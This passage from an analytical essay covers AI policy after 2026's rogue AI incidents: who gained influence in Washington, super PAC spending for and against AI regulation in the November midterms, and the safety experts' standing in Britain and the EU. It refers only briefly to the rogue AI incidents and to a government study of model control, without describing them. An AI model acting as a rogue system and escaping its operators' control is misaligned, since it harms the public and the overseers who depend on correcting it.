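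In Washington, security officials gained most from the shock, because they run the new force and will receive the companies' reports. Company heads kept their access and signed a pact that left them in charge of safety at their own companies. The president's science advisers got the job of writing a report. The catastrophic-risk experts gained no comparable role, and in September Trump's allies opened a new campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates close to effective altruism (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

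### Safety money in the November elections

Shut out of the White House, people who wanted stricter rules on AI spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. Curi reported in mid-October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties.

Their main opponent was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Brockman later withdrew a second $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the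 committee had received no new donations in the latest quarter. Hashim and Irwin think its biggest mistake was failing to foresee the rogue AI incidents and the backlash, which left it defending positions that voters would no longer accept, such as overriding state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them.

The largest network on the other side was Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million spent by committees that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry's power, against $27.9 million spent by Leading the Future's side. Other trackers give different totals. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites $79 million for all AI committees together. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, but that figure includes the cryptocurrency industry.

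The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, before the incidents became public. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

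In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now sit in Congress. But most of the Republicans it backed lost, which is a setback for the experts because they need support in both parties to pass a law. In the general election, every candidate opposed by two other committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost.

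These losses may not show what voters think about AI risk. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats. In a poll cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and other issues. The question also combined AI with data centers. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centers as the AI issue that shaped key races. People who vote against a data center may be thinking about electricity bills or the view from their homes rather than AI risk.

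A few candidates did campaign on the experts' main fear. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and beat his Republican opponent. Democrats won control of Congress, but a law on frontier AI would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

### Did the shock restore the experts?

In Washington, the incidents of 2026 revived part of the safety experts' agenda without their involvement. A task force run by intelligence and defence officials has ordered a study of model control and wants companies to report incidents. This is weak evidence of the experts' influence, because the attacks gave security officials their own reasons to ask for these measures. A final report that proposed outside testing or limits on development would be stronger evidence, because security officials would be less likely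 to suggest those on their own.

In Britain and the EU, the incidents helped experts who already had posts. The British institute received more money and the prime minister's attention, and the EU's scientific panel, appointed in June, was meeting about loss of control by October. Neither had to search for specialists the way Sunak had in 2023. The prediction that a new shock restores influence therefore seems to hold mainly where experts had kept an official position, but five months is a short time to judge it.

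The experts' American allies now have some of the ordinary political strength that Leicht thought they lacked, but this strength makes them look more like an interest group than an epistemic community. An election campaign financed largely by Anthropic and its staff makes Sacks's charge of self-interest easier to repeat, even if the people who made the warnings believe them.
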